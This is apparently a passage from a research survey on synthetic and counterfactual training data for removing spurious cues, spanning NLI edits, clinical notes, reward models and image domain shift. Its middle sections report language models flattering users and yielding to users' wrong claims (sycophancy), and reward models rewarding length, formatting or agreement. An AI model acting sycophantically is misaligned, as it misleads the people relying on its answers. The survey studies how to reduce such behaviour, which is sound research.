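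One set of test examples adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the right answer unchanged. Models trained on the edited data did worse on these examples than models trained on the ordinary pairs, or even on the 1,700 originals alone. Minimal edits also add little variety. The edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. Since writing a new pair takes about as long as editing one, Huang and colleagues see no obvious reason to collect edits as training data. They note that an earlier study of reading comprehension reached a similar conclusion.

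Edits helped with sentiment but not with entailment, and controlling for the amount of data cannot explain the difference, because the sentiment experiments also compared equal amounts. The two tasks differ in how many details can change the label. A sentence pair stops being an entailment if someone changes the verb, the number of people, the place or any of several other details, and one minimal edit changes only one of them.

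### Edits that miss some core features

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, show mathematically why this matters. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the core features x_r and spurious features x_s are lists of numbers with normal distributions:

x_r | y ~ N(yμ_r, σ_r²I) and x_s | y ~ N(yμ_s, σ_s²I)

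Each kind of feature thus forms one cloud of points around +μ for positive examples and another around −μ for negative ones. Only the relation between y and x_s may change at test time. Least squares on unlimited data gives a linear predictor with the weights

ŵ = Cov(x, x)⁻¹ Cov(x, y)

Core and spurious features play the same role in the training data, so both receive weight. The robust predictor gives the spurious features no weight. It is [Σ_r⁻¹μ_r, 0], where Σ_r is the covariance matrix of the core features.

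An ideal edit shifts the core features by −2yμ_r, which moves them from one label's distribution to the other's, and leaves the spurious features x_s unchanged. Each value of x_s then occurs once with each label. x_s therefore has zero covariance with both the label and the core features, so least squares gives exactly the robust predictor, even if nobody knows what the spurious features are.

Suppose the editors change only some of the core features, x_r1, and leave the others, x_r2, alone. The values of x_r2 then occur once with each label, as those of the spurious features do, so the least-squares predictor gives x_r2 no weight either. Joshi and He illustrate this with a premise about a woman whose two children are eating pizza. If every edit changes "eating" to "drinking", the model learns to rely on the verb and may accept a hypothesis about three children.

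Incomplete edits can therefore be worse than none. Joshi and He compare the two predictors on test data in which x_s is unrelated to the label. They measure error as the mean squared difference from the robust predictor's output. They assume that all variances are 1 and that μ_r and μ_s have length 1, so the squared length of μ_r1, the mean of the edited part, is the share of the core signal that the editors change. According to their Proposition 1, incomplete edits do worse than no edits if this share is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.768.

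The threshold appears to be 0.5 rather than 0.767, though the conclusion holds. Under the stated assumptions, the predictor trained on unedited data has an error of 1/6. If editors change a share a of the core signal, the error is (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)), which equals 1/6 at a = 0.5. The figure of 0.767 comes from ignoring the correlation between x_r1 and x_r2, which exists because both depend on the label. With a quarter of the signal edited, the error is 0.3, nearly twice the error without edits. The result depends on the test being fairly mild. If the spurious link is reversed at test time, the error without edits rises to 0.39, and incomplete edits are worse than no edits only if they change less than an eighth of the core signal.

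In *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) call this neglect of unedited core features "myopia". They compare predictors by the angle between each predictor's weights and the robust weights. When core and spurious signals are equally strong, the break-even point in their formula is also one half. They suggest that edits work better for sentiment because a review has relatively few core features, so the editors change most of them.

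### Training on one kind of edit

Joshi and He looked for this effect in real text by grouping the edited SNLI pairs according to what the worker had changed. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edited pairs of a single type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The table gives percentage accuracy on each type of edit in the test data, averaged over five runs.

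| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase replacements | Numbers | Negation | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Models trained on insertions scored 79.3% on insertions but only 55.0% on negation, where models trained on unedited data scored 69.3%. Edited data did worse than unedited data in 11 of the 15 cases where the training and test edits were of different types. Phrase replacements caused the least harm, probably because this broad category includes many changes that resemble the other types.

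Myopia may not be the only cause. Each edited set also contains less varied language, because it consists of 700 originals and their near-copies, while the ordinary set has 1,400 separate pairs. Training on the 700 originals alone would have helped separate the two explanations, but Joshi and He do not report that experiment.

Their second dataset, BoolQ, has yes-or-no questions about a passage. 683 edits replaced some of the 9,427 training examples, and models trained on one type of edit beat the baseline trained without edits in 10 of 12 tests on other types. This fits the linear model, because thousands of ordinary examples still link the unedited core features to the label. Those examples also preserve the spurious links, so mixing in a few edits is a compromise.

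With the total fixed at 1,400 examples, accuracy on the inference dataset MNLI rose as Joshi and He included more types of edit. As they increased the total, however, ordinary data overtook edited data at around 2,000 examples. Stronger pretraining also reduced the value of the edits. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI when trained on edited data and 59.7% when trained on ordinary data, while RoBERTa scored 70.0% and 73.8%.

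The edits also strengthened two spurious cues. Inserting "not" is an easy way to create a contradiction, and hypotheses with negation words were more often contradictions in the edited data than in the originals. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited data and 63.3% after training on ordinary data. Pairs whose premise contained nearly all the words of the hypothesis were also more often entailments in the edited data. Models trained on either kind of data got fewer than 10% of the non-entailment pairs right in HANS, a test set designed to detect reliance on such word overlap.

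In *Improving the Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) try to correct myopia during training instead of collecting more edits. One penalty favours features that predict the label equally well in the original and edited data. The other keeps a pair's representations similar in the parts that don't affect the prediction. With RoBERTa, the two penalties raised accuracy on MNLI from 71.0% to 72.7%.

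### Edits that keep the label

Changing the spurious attribute while keeping the label avoids the problem of unedited core features. In Joshi and He's linear model, if each example appears with both values of x_s and the same label, x_s becomes uninformative while x_r1 and x_r2 both stay linked to the label. However, someone has to identify the spurious attribute first, because edits that keep the label weaken only the cues they change. Edits that flip the label weaken every cue they leave unchanged, including cues nobody has identified.

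Feder and colleagues tested this second kind of edit on hospital notes, with the caregiver as the spurious attribute. Their theorems cover both exact and inexact edits of this kind. They describe two ways to estimate what another caregiver would have written, both of which rely on matched patients.

In the first, a language model receives a note together with notes that the other caregiver wrote about patients with the same label and similar medical data. The model is prompted to rewrite the original note in the style of the others. Since the patients are similar, the notes should differ mostly in style.

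The second method changes the vector that represents a note instead of its words. Suppose Dr A wrote both the last progress note and the discharge summary for patient i. The researchers look for a patient j with similar medications and laboratory results whose progress note also came from Dr A, but whose discharge summary came from Dr B. They then estimate the vector of the summary that Dr B would have written for patient i as

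x̂_i(B) = x_i,pre + (x_j − x_j,pre)

Here x_i,pre and x_j,pre are the vectors of the two progress notes, and x_j is the vector of patient j's discharge summary. Economists use the same calculation, called difference-in-differences, to estimate the effects of policies. The method assumes that the change from progress note to summary would have been the same for both patients. If patient j recovered from an infection between the two documents and patient i did not, the estimate for patient i will reflect that recovery as well as Dr B's style.

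### Results on other hospitals' notes

The main clinical results come from the calculation with vectors rather than from rewritten notes. The training notes, from MIMIC-III, were written by more than 3,500 authors in the critical care units of one Boston medical centre. To test how well models found medical conditions in a note, Feder and colleagues used records from three other institutions. Compared with ordinary training, their method raised precision (the share of reported conditions that were right) by more than 7 points and recall (the share of actual conditions found) by more than 8. Reweighting, GroupDRO and two penalties for dependence on the caregiver also helped, but less.

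Asking a language model for more notes gave the best results on MIMIC-III, but helped less on the other institutions' records than any method designed for distribution shift. Feder and colleagues found the same pattern for dividing notes into sections, which they tested on private data from another source. Similarly, untargeted images can raise average accuracy without helping the worst group.

They also trained classifiers to find personal details, such as demographic traits, in notes. On notes from other hospitals, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 66.9 to 71.9 with rewritten examples and to 70.0 with reweighting. The whole gain from rewritten examples came from precision, which rose from 53.3% to 59.8%.

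These results are good evidence that the method helps at other hospitals, but weaker evidence that it works by removing the caregiver's style. Hospitals also differ in many other ways, and none of these tests changed the link between caregiver and condition while keeping everything else fixed.

Feder and colleagues ran a more controlled test of rewriting on restaurant reviews. They selected reviews so that mentioning the food was correlated with the overall rating, then had GPT-4 rewrite each review in the style of matched reviews that differed in whether they mentioned food. On test data with a different correlation, accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. Reweighting reached 68%, and rewrites based on randomly paired reviews lowered accuracy to 62%. The comparison with random pairing somewhat favours the matched rewrites, because there were 2,537 of them and only 1,000 random ones. The classifier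 was also a simple word-count model, so a pretrained network might gain less.

Rewriting can make a label wrong, as a sample in the paper shows. Because the real notes are confidential, Feder and colleagues had GPT-4 invent a discharge summary and rewrite it as another doctor might. The shorter version leaves out the patient's history of hypertension. This omission is harmless if the classifier is meant to detect pneumonia, but it makes the label wrong if the classifier is meant to detect hypertension.

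### Machine-written training text

Early automatic edits were worse than human ones. In their later paper, Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT was 4.9 to 21.5 points more accurate on Amazon reviews when trained with human edits than when trained with the output of style-transfer programs, which convert positive reviews into negative ones and vice versa. Fan and colleagues compared human edits with two automatic methods based on a dictionary of related words. BERT's average accuracy on three other sentiment datasets was 85.4% when trained on the original reviews only and 89.0% with human edits added. Adding automatic edits instead gave 86.8% with one method and 81.2% with the other, which was worse than adding no edits.

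Language models can now write fluent edits cheaply, but the quality of those edits still matters. *DISCO*, as described in *COFFEQA* (2026), uses one language model to generate edited examples and another to discard bad ones, then trains a smaller model on the rest. *Macro* (2026) tested three sources of machine-written counterfactuals on two multilingual classification datasets. Only its own method improved accuracy on both, while examples from direct prompting lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%. These experiments used ordinary test sets, so they measure the quality of the edits more than robustness. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) tested models on counterfactuals written by people. Training on machine-written counterfactuals generally improved accuracy on a topic-classification dataset in all the languages tested. However, the test examples still resemble the training data, since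 both include texts edited to change their label.

Models generate much synthetic text from scratch instead of editing existing examples, and they may copy spurious cues from their training data. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, expected training on such text to make models less robust. They trained Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, to write new inference examples like those in MNLI. They then trained other copies of Llama-2-7B on amounts of MNLI ranging from none to all of it, followed by up to 73,080 of the new examples. They used MNLI to measure general accuracy and HANS to measure reliance on word overlap.

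The expected pattern of rising MNLI accuracy and falling HANS accuracy appeared clearly only for the model that started with 20,000 real examples. HANS accuracy also fell considerably for the model that had seen all of MNLI, but not steadily as the synthetic data increased. But in most settings, further training on real examples raised HANS accuracy more, or lowered it less, than training on synthetic ones.

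The harm may have been limited because word overlap predicted entailment about as well in the synthetic data as in the real data. Zhang and Pavlick found that 3.9% of synthetic entailments had hypotheses made up entirely of words from the premise, compared with 1.6% of real ones. But what a model can learn from this overlap depends on how well it predicts the label, and about 92% of the synthetic examples with complete overlap were entailments, compared with about 90% of the real ones. When Zhang and Pavlick selected synthetic examples so that overlap predicted entailment perfectly, accuracy fell towards zero on the HANS examples where overlap is misleading.

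Copying a dataset's correlations into synthetic data thus does little more harm than the original correlations, but it doesn't remove them. The study covers one fairly small model, one task and one round of generation. Results may differ over repeated rounds, in which models train on the output of earlier models.

### Edits as tests and at the time of use

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses machine-written edits to check which cues a classifier relies on, without training on the edits. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes possible cues as small programs, such as one that checks whether a hypothesis contains "never". Statistical tests then identify the cues that predict a label. Another language model removes each of these cues from real examples while preserving the meaning, and a third checks the result. If the classifier's probability for the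 associated label falls, the classifier was using the cue.

A model doesn't necessarily use every correlation in its training data. Of ten cues in MNLI, including word overlap and negation, BERT used nine and RoBERTa six. In sentiment data, Ravuru and Srivastava's method found cues that predicted the label, but the classifier used none of them, and correcting for them did not help. For the inference models, Ravuru and Srivastava formed balanced groups of real examples based on the cues those models were found to use, then refitted the last layer with DFR, which raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.58 points. On a dataset of toxic comments, worst-group accuracy was 70.1%, the same as DFR achieved with human group labels. The edits never enter the training set, so their artefacts cannot become new cues.

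Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, edit each text when the classifier is used. To predict someone's occupation from a biography without relying on gender, a language model writes a version for each gender, and the method averages the classifier's predictions. For a binary label, and under much the same assumptions as Feder and colleagues make, the prediction for the version with attribute value s satisfies

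logit(prediction) = logit f*(x) + λ(s), where λ(s) = log[P(s | Y = 1)/P(s | Y = 0)]

The logit of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), and f*(x) is the best prediction from the core features alone. The attribute therefore shifts the logit by the same amount for every text.

Suppose 95% of the nurses in the training data are women, compared with 5% of people in other jobs, and the duties in a biography suggest an 80% chance that the person is a nurse. The classifier gives 98.7% for the female version and 17.4% for the male one. Their average, 58%, is below the correct 80%, but averaging still ranks biographies in the same order as f* because the average rises whenever f* does. To recover the right probability, the method has to weight the versions by how common each gender is in the training data among people with those duties. Matton and colleagues estimate these weights from the probability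 the language model assigns to each version, and use equal weights if checks suggest the estimates are unreliable.

In tests with six language models on two datasets, averaging a classifier's answers over several edited versions of each text often came close to the performance of models fine-tuned on balanced data. The method needs no labelled examples or access to the model's weights, but every prediction requires several edits and classifier runs. The theory assumes that the classifier has learned the true probabilities in its training data, including how they depend on the core features. If training stalled once the classifier had learned the shortcut, averaging would remove the shortcut and leave little to predict with.

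## Language-model experiments on flattery, length and format

Language models can also learn spurious cues from instructions and human preferences. A model may follow the user's stated opinion even when that opinion is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. It may also write long or heavily formatted answers because such answers received more approval during training. Several groups have tried to break these links with synthetic examples.

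### How the cues enter preference data

Human preferences usually reach a language model through a reward model, a second network that scores answers. Its training data consist of prompts with two answers each, and a label for the one that a person or another model preferred. In the most common form, the reward model gives answer y to prompt x a score r(x, y) and estimates the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ as

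σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores. They can instead use best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the highest-scoring one. Both procedures favour whatever the reward model overrates, so they can amplify a small bias.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, report that the preferred answer was the longer one in about 60% of their training pairs. Length isn't purely spurious, because a longer answer may contain more useful information, but a reward model can favour longer answers even when they don't. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, sampled 2,500 training pairs and found that when only one answer used list-style formatting, people chose it 65.5% of the time. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time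 Intervention* (2026) identifies paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as further format cues. Sycophancy also enters through preference data. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, cite evidence that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which answer people prefer.

### Claims that are true or false whatever the user thinks

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to remove sycophancy with synthetic data in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. They studied Flan-PaLM, a family of Google models trained to follow instructions, with 8 to 540 billion parameters. All but the smallest model rejected false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 almost every time when the user gave no opinion, but the models tended to agree when the user claimed to be a mathematics professor and endorsed the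 sum.

To make training data, Wei and colleagues turned labelled examples from 17 public text datasets into claims. A phrase labelled as positive, such as "this movie is great", gives the true claim that its sentiment is positive and the false claim that it isn't. In each prompt, an invented linguistics professor agreed or disagreed with the claim, and the model had to choose "Agree" or "Disagree". The right answer depended only on whether the claim was true, so the professor's opinion didn't help predict it, just as the background doesn't help predict the type of bird in a balanced set of bird images.

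They drew 100,000 of these prompts and, for each model, removed the claims it judged wrongly when shown them without the opinions. A model that can't tell whether a claim is true has nothing to use in place of the opinion, so training on that claim teaches it to answer at random. The theory similarly requires that the core features be recoverable from the input. On the false sums, the 62-billion-parameter model was almost always right after training with this filter and behaved erratically without it.

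Wei and colleagues mixed the remaining prompts with ordinary instruction data at a ratio of five to one and trained each model for 1,000 steps. They then ran two tests that differed from the training data. The first asked for opinions on politics, philosophy and language research, where no answer is correct. The models matched the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often than before. The second used the false sums, although the training claims contained no mathematics. The three larger models now rejected nearly all of the sums despite the user's endorsement, but the smallest always accepted them, even though it had improved by 8.8% on the opinion questions.

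These tests covered new subject matter but kept the same dialogue format and multiple-choice answers. The sums were also all false, so a model that always disagreed would have scored 100%. Wei and colleagues did not test true sums because the models, especially the small ones, could not reliably recognise them as correct even without a stated opinion. Scores on two general benchmarks did not fall, but neither benchmark would show whether the models had begun to rely on another cue.

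### Other kinds of flattery, and users who are right

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) did test other cues. It trained GPT-3.5 to reason consistently whether or not the user suggested an answer. On new tasks, biased reasoning in response to these suggestions fell to 14% of its earlier rate. It fell to 34% of its earlier rate when the user instead asked "Are you sure?", a cue absent from the training data. Training also reduced biased reasoning more than a control did on every other untrained cue except the position of the answers, perhaps because position adds no text that the model can learn to ignore. When the training data used one phrasing of the suggestion instead of several, biased reasoning on the untrained cues fell only to 80% of its earlier rate. Wei and colleagues used a single template, so their models may not have generalised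 as well to other kinds of pressure.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applied the 2023 recipe to SmolLM, a small open model, and the model's sycophancy score on 100 true-or-false test questions fell from 0.24 to 0.01. A small model can therefore learn to ignore the cue. But the training questions came from the same dataset as the test questions, so the result doesn't show that SmolLM would pass a test like the false sums, which Flan-PaLM's smallest version failed.

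A model that has learned to ignore users' opinions may reject useful corrections. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested this by taking 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and adding a tentative hint with the correct answer. It found that training models simply to be sceptical can make them reject true information. Models trained with its own method, which rewards careful reasoning, accepted between 64.8% and 79.6% of the hints.

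*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) compared how models respond to unsupported pressure and to genuine evidence. Several remedies that made models yield less to pressure also made them less likely to change their answers when given good evidence. The two behaviours depend on overlapping neurons and attention heads, which may explain why they are hard to separate. A model can therefore score lower on sycophancy just by changing its answers less often, without judging evidence any better.

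Agreement is only one kind of sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that models represent agreeing with users and praising them along independent internal directions, so a model that stops repeating users' opinions may still flatter their work.

### Synthetic pairs for reward models

Reward models need a different kind of example, because each label compares two answers. Liu and colleagues' robust reward model (RRM) method pairs existing answers with prompts they weren't written for. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, which has a language model rewrite answers to change one quality.

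| Data | Prompt | Two answers | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The answers' own | Preferred and rejected answers | Preferred answer wins |
| RRM | The first answer's own | An answer to this prompt and one to another prompt | On-topic answer wins |
| RRM | Unrelated to both | Two answers to other prompts | Tie |
| Crome | The answers' own | An answer and a copy with one quality made worse | Original wins |
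| Crome | The answers' own | An answer and a copy with one quality improved | Improved copy wins |
| Crome | Unrelated to both | Two answers to another question | Tie |

RRM can create 14 new pairs for each original one, eight with a winner and six ties. The on-topic and off-topic answers come from the same pool, so the longer answer wins half of the eight on average. If the longer answer wins 60% of the original pairs, it wins only about 51% of the original and new pairs that have a winner. The same reasoning applies to any other cue that doesn't depend on the prompt, including cues nobody has listed.

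In the original pairs, both answers fit the prompt and the longer one is still preferred 60% of the time. A reward model could therefore learn to use length only when both answers are on topic, which is nearly always the case in best-of-n selection. Liu and colleagues argue that their augmented data remove any effect of cues such as length on the learned preference, but their proof doesn't exclude this possibility. Qraitem and colleagues identified a similar problem with images, where adding synthetic pictures doesn't change the link between label and background among the photographs.

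Crome's quality edits can narrow the loophole by adding pairs in which both answers fit the prompt. The new pairs are free of the length cue only if the worse answer is as likely to be longer as shorter.

### Results with unrelated prompts

Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on 700,000 pairs. They then took a random half of the possible new pairs and kept those for which this model's estimated probability was off by at least 0.2. The resulting RRM training set had 2.4 million pairs.

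They used both reward models to select answers and to train a language model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model directly towards preferred answers and away from rejected ones. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval-2 benchmark, statistically corrected for length. ODIN is an earlier method that separates length from quality in the reward.

| Use of the reward model | Reward model | Win rate (%) | Mean length (characters) |
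|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | Ordinary | 36.9 | 3,072 |
| Best of 8 | RRM | 47.7 | 1,770 |
| Best of 64 | Ordinary | 40.5 | 2,992 |
| Best of 64 | RRM | 62.8 | 1,770 |
| DPO | Ordinary | 33.5 | 2,416 |
| DPO | ODIN | 48.3 | 1,559 |
| DPO | RRM | 52.5 | 1,723 |

RRM produced better answers by this measure, and much shorter ones. With DPO, ODIN, which targets only length, gained 14.8 points compared with RRM's 19.0, so much of RRM's improvement may come from removing the length cue. RRM was also trained on more than three times as many pairs as the ordinary model, and Liu and colleagues did not test the effect of quantity separately. Omitting the ties lowered the DPO win rate only to 51.7%.

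To test a cue other than length, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred answers and retrained both RRM and the ordinary reward model. When they then randomly added the phrase to candidate answers, best-of-n selection chose answers containing it less often with RRM than with the ordinary model. This is good evidence that the method can weaken a cue without anyone identifying it beforehand, at least when the cue is a fixed phrase.

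On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, RRM raised average accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to spurious cues mattering less in mathematics and code. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that the augmentation works.

### Results with quality and style edits

Crome uses a language model to identify which qualities matter for a question, such as factuality or relevance, and then to change one of them in an answer. For pairs of answers labelled as ties, the loss is −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], where Δ is the difference between the two answers' scores. This loss is smallest when the scores are equal.

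Crome reached 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 82.5% for RRM and 81.2% for ordinary training, using Gemma-2-9B as the base model and a reward model that compares answers in pairs. Crome's largest gains over RRM were in safety (12.4 points) and reasoning (7.1 points). But on the harder chat comparisons, Crome did worse than RRM in three of six combinations of base model and reward-model type.

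Srivastava and colleagues also tested 23 changes that preserve an answer's meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text, and Crome did better on 21 of them. But its accuracy fell almost as much as RRM's from RewardBench to this test (19.8% compared with 21.5%), so most of Crome's lead on the altered answers reflects its higher accuracy on the originals.

Crome's main version never edits style deliberately. One variant rewrites the worse answer to match the better one's content, keeping the worse answer's style, and labels the rewrite and the better answer a tie. This variant did best on the altered answers, beating RRM by 12.5%, while the main version did best on RewardBench. Another variant labels an answer and its paraphrase a tie. Srivastava and colleagues warn that both kinds of rewrite may accidentally change the content, which would make the tie label wrong.

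For best-of-n selection, each reward model chose answers from the same language model's output, and GPT-4 judged the chosen answers. The last column excludes ties.

| n | Crome wins (%) | Ordinary model wins (%) | Ties (%) | Crome's share of decided cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1 | 13.9 | 58.1 | 67 |
| 8 | 34.3 | 17.2 | 48.4 | 67 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 20.5 | 39.5 | 66 |
| 32 | 44.8 | 21.9 | 33.3 | 67 |

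At every n, Crome won about two thirds of the comparisons that were not ties, so its lead grew with n only because ties became rarer. RRM lost to Crome by almost the same margin as the ordinary model did, so this comparison does not show the large advantage over ordinary training that Liu and colleagues found. The two papers used different training data and judging methods.

### Edits aimed at named cues

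Bharadwaj and colleagues chose five cues in advance: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model exaggerated one cue in an answer, then rewrote that version to remove the exaggeration. Both rewrites carry traces of rewriting, so these traces are less likely to affect the comparison between them.

Reward models and language models used as judges disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of such pairs. Further training on pairs in which the exaggerated answer always lost reduced the disagreement to 32.5% and left RewardBench accuracy roughly unchanged. The gain is modest and was measured on the same five cues. Marking the exaggerated answer as the loser is also wrong wherever people like the added feature. Reward models preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time but disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs, so people evidently liked the structure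 too.

### When one bias replaces another

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether suppressing one cue strengthens another. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token generated. With the strongest penalty, mean response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens and accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark did not change. But accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

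Their explanation is that reward models favour confident answers and that a length penalty discourages hedging. But confidence rose only slightly, and they did not test directly whether the model relied more on confidence as a cue. The fall in accuracy is clearer, although its size is uncertain (the 95% interval for the final figure is 29% to 52%). The experiment used a penalty instead of synthetic data, so it suggests a possible risk for methods like RRM and Crome but does not show that they have the same problem.

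They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a bias that has gone from one that has moved. The probability that a trained model gives answer y is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

where π_ref is the starting model and β controls how strongly training keeps the new model close to it. The same reward model can therefore produce different behaviour from different starting models, and a fixed test set cannot reveal this. RewardBench has this limitation. Best-of-n selection and DPO avoid it, provided that researchers also measure other cues in the resulting answers.

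None of the 30 mitigation papers that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reports enough to rule out such a move. Liu and colleagues tracked only length in their trained model's answers. The available measurements for Crome are length and refusals of harmless requests, and those refusals rose by 0.1 to 0.7 points. Neither group measured confidence or flattery in the final answers. Kim and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one cited earlier under that name, trained on counterfactual preference pairs and raised the length-controlled win rate from 19.0% to 37.2%. They tested how their reward model handled length using only pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer, so a reward model that had learned to favour short answers would have passed.

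Even the cue that a correction targets can persist in a form that the test does not measure. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published correction that subtracts the part of each score that length predicts. Across five reward models, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 over all answers. Among answers to the same prompt, which best-of-n selection compares, it rose from 0.103 to 0.116, and most of the models now tended to score shorter answers higher.

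Attempts to remove sycophancy from inside reward models have also given mixed results. *One Bias After Another* (2026) removed the internal direction that separates agreement with a user from disagreement. One recent 8-billion-parameter reward model then abandoned a correct answer for the user's wrong one less often on general-knowledge questions (36.2%, down from 50.0%) but more often on mathematics (88.7%, up from 75.6%).

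## Experiments on transfer to conditions absent from the real training data

A model that has stopped using a spurious cue can still fail on backgrounds, drawing styles or cameras absent from its real training data. Synthetic data can supply these conditions. For instance, a generator can turn photographs of elephants into sketches. Interpreting an improvement under new conditions therefore requires knowing whether the synthetic images contained those conditions, and whether the generator had learned them from its own training data.

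### Varying a simulator until it covers reality

Robotics researchers faced this problem before text-to-image generators were available. Training a robot's vision in a simulator is cheap, but rendered scenes look different from camera images. Domain randomisation varies the simulator's appearance so widely that the real world looks like one more variation. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) gives the training loss as

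L_DR = E_e E_x E_{y|x,e} [ℓ(o(x, e), y)]

Here o(x, e) is the rendered image, y is its label, x represents relevant properties such as an object's position, and e represents irrelevant ones such as its texture. The simulator sets x and e independently. If e doesn't affect the label, minimising the loss pushes the network to ignore e, much as the augmented risk of Feder and colleagues does for a caregiver's writing style. Like that risk, the loss averages only over the values of e that occur in training.

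In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained networks on simulated images to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. They gave every surface a random flat colour, gradient or checker pattern, with no attempt at realism, and varied the lights, the camera position and the number of distracting objects, from none to ten. The average error was about 1.5 cm on 480 real webcam images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using two of these networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

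The networks handled only the kinds of variation they had trained on. When Tobin and colleagues randomised textures and lights but left distracting objects out of the training scenes, the error in cluttered real scenes rose from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm, although it barely changed for an object on its own. The clutter in training did not have to match the clutter in the real scenes, however. A network trained to find a can of Spam among geometric blocks also found it among food packages it had never seen, and the robot picked it up in 9 of 10 trials. In practice, according to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers first build a simulator close to the real setup and calibrate it, so that the randomised versions cover the variation in the real world.

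A program can control how generated images vary instead of leaving the variation to chance. In *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) train a classifier on generated images until its accuracy on a small set of real ones stops rising. They then generate images that it classifies with low confidence, by steering each denoising step towards higher entropy, −Σ p log p, over the predicted class probabilities p. With two classes, the entropy is 0.06 when one class has a probability of 99% and 0.69 when each has 50%. On ImageNet, the method beat earlier methods that trained only on synthetic images, while using an eighth as many images. It also beat training on real photographs by up to 15% on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which test the same classes in drawings and other renderings. The generator had an advantage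 on these tests because such generators learn from web images, which include many drawings, while the real training photographs include few.

### From one visual style to others

Yuan, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Not Just Pretty Pictures*, studied this kind of transfer in the most detail. They trained classifiers on pictures in one style or setting, supplemented with generated images, and tested them on the others. They used four benchmarks, three of which belong to DomainBed, a standard test suite. PACS has 7 classes of paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. Office-Home has 65 classes in artistic images, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. NICO++ has 60 classes photographed in six settings, such as autumn, dim light and water. DomainNet has 345 classes in six styles, from photographs to quick doodles.

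Their main method, SDEdit, adds noise to a real picture and then uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 to remove the noise, guided by a prompt such as "a sketch of an elephant". They edited each training picture once for every test style, and during training paired each original with a randomly chosen edit. They also generated images from text alone, and fetched real images from the web with the same prompts. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 in per cent, averaged over the choices of training style.

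| Added images | PACS | Office-Home | NICO++ | DomainNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 61.9 | 70.0 | 25.3 | 54.8 |
| PixMix | 67.1 | 61.4 | 69.5 | 25.5 | 55.9 |
| Best earlier augmentation for each benchmark | 68.9 | 63.0 | 70.6 | 26.5 | 57.3 |
| Edits by SDEdit | 76.4 | 64.7 | 71.1 | 31.9 | 61.0 |
| Generated from text alone | 83.7 | 67.6 | 71.5 | 40.8 | 65.9 |
| Real images from the web | 82.9 | 70.1 | 70.4 | 31.1 | 63.6 |

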